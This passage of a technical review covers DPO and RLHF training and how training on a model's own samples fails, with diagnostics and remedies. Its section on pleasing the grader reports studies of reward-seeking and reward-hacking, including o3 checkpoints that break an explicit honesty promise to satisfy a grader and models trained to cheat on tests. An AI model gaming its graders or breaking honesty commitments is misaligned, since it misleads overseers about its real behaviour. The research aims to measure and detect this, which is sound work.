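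All of this assumes that the two methods aim for the same policy in principle. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they do so only under a condition on the reference model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-based method.) Write gap(π) for log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). The formula for the ideal policy then gives

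gap(π_opt) = gap(π_ref) + ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / β

If β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 adds 5 to the gap. A reference model with a gap of −8 then gives an ideal policy with a gap of −3, which is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues state that the objectives are equivalent only if the ideal gap is positive for every pair. When it isn't, as in this example, they argue that reward-based training stops at the ideal gap of −3, while DPO keeps raising it.

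This condition shows when the ideal policy ranks a pair as the judges do, but not whether the two methods share an optimum. With a reward difference of 0.5, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer the chosen response only 62% of the time. If the data contain both labels in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of −3. If the pair appears once, with one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whether the ideal gap is −3 or +3. The theorem of Swamy and colleagues therefore has no condition on the ranking, though the version with a reference model also assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy. In practice, most pairs have a single label and training stops early, so the two methods usually produce different policies.

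The condition is still useful as a warning about fixed pairs. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference model's gaps had a standard deviation of about 47, no doubt partly because the two responses differ in length. For a pair with a gap of −47, the weight in the DPO update falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the policy assigns both responses equal probability. Training on that pair therefore almost stops before the policy assigns the chosen response a higher probability. Refreshing the reference model restores the weight.

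But the 45.5% figure depends on the units of the reward. The average reward difference in these data was only about 0.02. Kim and colleagues multiplied score differences from the reward model ArmoRM by 100 before treating them as Bradley-Terry rewards. If the same scaling suits these data, the average correction to the gap would be 20 instead of 0.2, and fewer pairs would fail.

A poor reference model hurts offline DPO. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 15.5% to 17.2%, compared with 24.3% to 27.6% for a version of the loss that requires a larger margin. They did not test whether fresh samples would also have raised the win rates.

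### Telling the explanations apart

The coverage and separate-judge explanations are compatible, and each accounts for a result that the other cannot. DP3O improved on DPO without sampling anything, so better coverage cannot be the reason. In the protein experiments of Kalisz and colleagues, a program computed the true score for both methods, and both had the same number of judge calls. The advantage of online training there cannot come from a learned judge, and better coverage is a natural explanation. The claim that judging is easier than writing would explain why the learned judge is good, so it supports the separate-judge explanation.

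In the closed case, both seem to be needed. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO only matched offline DPO when the reward model judged samples from the starting policy, which had also generated the reward model's training pairs. Online DPO did better when the reward model judged samples from a policy that training had already changed.

A direct test would train four policies from the same starting model and the same human-labelled pairs. Two would use the stored responses, one with the original labels and one with a reward model's probabilities. The other two would use fresh samples, one with the reward model's hard choices and one with its probabilities. If the separate judge matters more, using the reward model's probabilities on stored responses should close most of the gap with fresh samples. If coverage matters more, fresh samples should do better with either kind of label, and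 their advantage should grow with the distance between the starting model and the ideal one.

Repeating the shuffling experiment on a current model, and training until the loss stops falling, would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of order. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest the policy had needed only the right pairs. If the gap remained, order would matter in its own right, and even a well-chosen stored dataset could not fully replace sampling.

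## How training on own samples fails and how to detect it

The feedback loop that improves coverage each round can also compound errors. A wrong label changes the policy, which then generates the samples for the next update. The training loss rarely reveals the problem because it measures only how well the policy fits the labels. Most useful checks therefore test the policy against something outside the loop, such as a second judge, a fixed set of responses or an earlier copy of the model.

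### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. It begins with selecting responses by score. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 above average, of which about 1.25 is quality and the rest is error.

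Half the apparent gain from this kind of selection is not a real improvement, but the responses don't get worse. Quality falls when the features that inflate the score also do harm. For example, if a judge gives longer answers higher scores, quality may improve until the answers contain everything the user needs, then decline as they fill with padding.

To detect this, a developer can sample responses to held-out prompts at regular checkpoints and have a second judge compare them with the starting model's responses. If the training judge's score keeps rising after the second judge's score has peaked, the best checkpoint is probably near that peak. The second judge should be trained on different data, since two judges trained on the same pairs are likely to share errors. Human labels are a better test, but reliably detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 comparisons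 per checkpoint, so it makes sense to use a model for frequent checks and human labels for the few most important decisions.

Validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, ran offline DPO on UltraFeedback pairs with several base models. For every model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

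The proposed remedy, PEPO, makes DPO less likely to favour responses that have little support in the data. It splits the pairs into a few subsets and trains a separate policy on each, using small add-on weights. It then generates text using the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, after adjusting for differences in the policies' overall levels. Suppose three policies give response A probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05, and response B 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Averaging would favour A, but taking the lowest value favours B by 6 to 1 because one policy gives A a probability of only 0.05.

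PEPO has a proven bound on how much data it needs, which depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. A response that this policy produces half the time and that makes up 1% of the data adds 0.5²/0.01, or 25, to the coverage number. The known guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy the model could represent. If some response appears only once in a million samples, the coverage number for DPO can reach a million, because one possible policy produces only that response.

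With two or three subsets, PEPO's win rate levelled off, while DPO's had fallen. At its best checkpoint, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model. Two earlier corrections, χ²PO and DPO with an added imitation term, won 70.7% and 69.7%. The guarantees for these two methods require the developer to know which distribution produced the responses. UltraFeedback doesn't meet this condition. Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's lead to narrow on pairs written entirely by the starting model, which do meet it.

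The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For text, that number is too large for the proof to give a usable figure. The method also produces an ensemble rather than a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training better than a round in the middle. It also cannot correct a consistent bias. If the labels favour long answers throughout the data, models trained on any subset will learn the same preference.

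### A stale judge

A reward model learns from a particular set of responses. As training changes the policy, the new responses may differ so much from that set that the reward model's scores become unreliable.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter policy, using a 0.5-billion-parameter judge trained on human-labelled pairs. The loss gave more weight to pairs on which the judge was confident. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

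| Judge and responses | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, stored pairs | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Small judge, fresh samples | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Ready-made reward model, fresh samples | 85.3% | 66.9% |

The small judge gave worse results on fresh samples than on stored pairs, although fresh samples usually help. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, and in their map of text embeddings the policy's responses lie apart from the stored ones. But the ready-made reward model was about the same size, and they do not describe updating either model during training, so staleness alone cannot explain a gap of 30 points. The small judge agreed with people on only about 63% of stored dialogue pairs, so even a small loss of accuracy would leave it close to guessing. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 73.3% for what appears to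 be the same offline setting on dialogue.

How bad can a judge become before training does harm? For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the relevant quantity is

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so a correct answer receives 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Python problems and found that accuracy on validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with a sharp switch at zero. For a judge that compares two responses, the corresponding boundary is 50% accuracy. The summary model's score of 46.2% would be consistent with the judge's accuracy having fallen below 50% on fresh samples, but Afzali and colleagues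 did not measure its accuracy there.

A developer can measure the judge's accuracy by having people or a stronger model label a few hundred fresh pairs each round. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60%. The obvious remedy is to add these pairs to the judge's training data. Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the judge continuously but leave this to future work, so their only direct evidence is for choosing a better judge at the start.

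### Judging its own responses

If the policy is also the judge, every update changes both. An update that makes a phrase more common may also raise the grade the model gives that phrase. If it does, the next update makes the phrase even more common.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then assigned its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong trained it with GRPO for 600 updates and repeated the run 60 times. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one described its answer as "a full Band 10/10".

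The rating reply was rewarded for giving any valid number, so the training did not directly reward generous grades. Instead, the answers changed in ways that got high grades. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is close to a worst case because the model was small, there were no grading criteria, and most of the questions had no checkable answer. Drift would probably be slower with clear criteria and factual tasks.

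Researchers can measure drift in a model's judging by having the model from each round grade the same few hundred stored responses. The responses stay the same, so any change in their grades or ranking comes from the judge. Rising grades on new responses are harder to interpret because the responses may have improved.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the judge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a method in which an earlier checkpoint of the model labels the preferences. A frozen judge cannot drift, but the policy can still exploit its errors, so the developer needs a second judge.

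### Decline over rounds

Performance can also fall in later rounds when an outside model supplies the labels. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the policy generated new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them, and a program flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. This tests the effect of noisy labels rather than self-judging. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model.

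| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, the model improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, its performance peaked in the second round. With 50% or 70% flipped, it declined steadily, as expected, because the labels carry no information at 50% and are mostly wrong at 70%.

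The decline at 10% needs another explanation because most labels were still right. Fu and Xue attribute it to the reference model. Each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, so the KL penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards a model without the earlier errors.

They build the next reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far. A short optimisation chooses the weights in this average so that the merged model favours chosen over rejected responses, and an extra term keeps the weights from concentrating on one policy. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. A plain average reached 63.7%, and removing the extra term gave 63.0%.

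Merging also added 6.9 points with clean labels, where there was no decline to repair, so it must do more than cancel noise. It may help by keeping the reference closer to the starting model. Fu and Xue do not report a run with the starting model as a frozen reference, which would test that idea. Robust DPO, which takes less compute and corrects the loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels, also did fairly well, reaching 65.9%. With any method, developers should evaluate every round with an outside judge and keep the best model, which may not be the last.

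### Falling probability of the chosen response

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen response can become less likely without any rise in the loss. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of −1 (chosen) and −6 (rejected) give a margin of 0.5, and so do +2 and −3. But in the first case the policy is less than half as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, while in the second it is about seven times as likely.

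Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss for a pair approaches its minimum of zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability.

Pairs sampled from one model may make this worse because they often share much of their wording. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the changes are proportional to

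change in log π(chosen) = |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

change in log π(rejected) = g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

Suppose g_c has length 1 and g_r has length 2, as can happen when the policy assigns a lower probability to the rejected text. If the responses have nothing in common, the dot product g_c · g_r is 0, and the changes are +1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one. If they are very similar, the dot product might be 1.8, and the changes are −0.8 and −2.2, so the margin still widens but the chosen response becomes less likely.

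Drawing new samples during training limits the damage. If the lost probability goes to bad responses, some of them will appear in the next batch, where the judge can reject them. This may be why Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen responses fell less with online training.

To check whether training is making chosen responses less likely, developers should save a few hundred of them from the first round and track their log-ratios separately from those of the rejected responses. Fresh samples are a poor substitute because their average log-ratio is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative. Some decline in the saved responses' log-ratios is normal as the policy finds better answers, but it is a warning sign if scores from an outside judge don't improve.

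One remedy is to add an imitation term, α · (−log π(chosen)), to the loss. According to Cho and colleagues, α is hard to set. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the imitation term's gradient on the chosen response is at least ten times as large as DPO's, so training becomes mostly imitation. In their analysis of a single pair, α = 0.1 was too weak to change DPO's behaviour, and α = 10 moved the policy far from the reference.

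Their own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(rejected) = λ · π(rejected) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected)

Once the rejected response is already unlikely, lowering its probability further barely reduces the loss. With λ = 0.5, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give a margin of about 0.26, but −1 and −6 give −0.03, which is worse than at the start of training. Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability. The proof assumes a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, so this bound is not guaranteed when training on many pairs. They report better results than with the other losses, but they did not test the method on fresh samples.

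### Loss of variety

Training can also make a model's responses too much alike. Suppose a judge scores concise answers 0.05 higher than equally good detailed ones. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of a concise answer by e^(0.05/β), which is about 1.6 for β = 0.1 and 148 for β = 0.01. As shown earlier, ten rounds at β = 0.1 with a refreshed reference model can amount to one round at β = 0.01, so even this slight preference can make nearly all responses concise.

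Chance can have a similar effect. If two methods solve a problem equally well, one will usually appear more often among a batch's correct samples. The update then makes that method more common in the next batch.

Average accuracy can rise even as a model loses the ability to solve some problems. For example, a model might solve each of 100 problems 30% of the time before training, then always solve 45 of them and never solve the other 55 afterward. Its accuracy on one attempt rises from 30% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts falls from 94% to 45%. Developers should therefore track both figures, along with the number of distinct answers or approaches per prompt.

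This model has also stopped learning. With eight samples per prompt, the share of prompts that give a usable pair has fallen from 94% to zero, even though the model still fails on more than half the problems. Any remaining update may come from a format bonus. The share of groups with identical scores is easy to log, and a steady rise means more of the sampling is wasted.

New prompts of medium difficulty restore the signal but not the lost variety. To recover variety, a developer can raise β, replace the reference less often or return to an earlier checkpoint. Some loss functions protect variety directly. In agent tests, for example, Direct Diversity Optimization raised both success and the range of successful routes.

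### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and act on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model might be able to cheat on a software test but refrain because it expects a grader to notice. That model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. Its behaviour looks right, so evaluators cannot detect the reward-seeking from ordinary scores.

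In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model seeks reward or follows its developer. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the developer's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. A model that follows its developer should act on the leadership's preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should act on the grader's. They put the preferences in training documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

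They applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' coding style also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. Their sensitivity to the preferences of other authorities changed comparatively little.

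Training a model to reward-hack had a similar effect. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it trained to cheat on tests.

The o3 result may not apply to every training run. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. This course project examined a much smaller training effort, so it suggests limits to the finding but doesn't refute it.

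Differences in how varied the training tasks are may explain some of this. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets about 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but only about 10 if there are 100. A habit of working out what the grader checks could benefit from all 1,000 in either case. The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

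Højmark and colleagues and van der Weij and colleagues both study reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, but the mechanism should carry over to online DPO. If a response is preferred because it contains reasoning about the judge, the loss raises the probability of the whole response, including that reasoning. Offline DPO on other models' text offers less opportunity for this because the policy's own outputs are not judged. A typical DPO stage is also short and keeps the policy close to the reference model. The risk is probably greatest in long online runs with many automatic graders, but checking this would require applying the document test before and after a DPO stage.

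Reading the model's reasoning is an easier check, but it misses cases. In other tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. There is no established remedy. Adding more training tasks may not help, since a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly also gets full reward on those. Fixing graders that reward cheating at least removes one incentive.

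### Symptoms, measurements and remedies

| Symptom | Measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises while quality falls | Second judge or human labels at each checkpoint | Stop at the peak, or use a more cautious method such as PEPO |
| The judge misranks new responses | Its accuracy on newly labelled samples | Retrain or replace the judge |
| The model's grades for itself drift | Grades for a fixed set of responses | Freeze the judge |
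| Later rounds make the model worse | Outside evaluation after every round | Keep the best round, clean the labels or merge references |
| Chosen responses become less likely | Log-ratios of saved responses | Bounded loss or a carefully weighted imitation term |
| Responses become alike | Success in one attempt and in several | Higher β or a loss that protects variety |
| Whole groups get the same score | Share of such groups | New prompts of medium difficulty |
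| Behaviour follows the grader, not the developer | Fine-tuning on contrasting documents | None established; fix graders that reward cheating |
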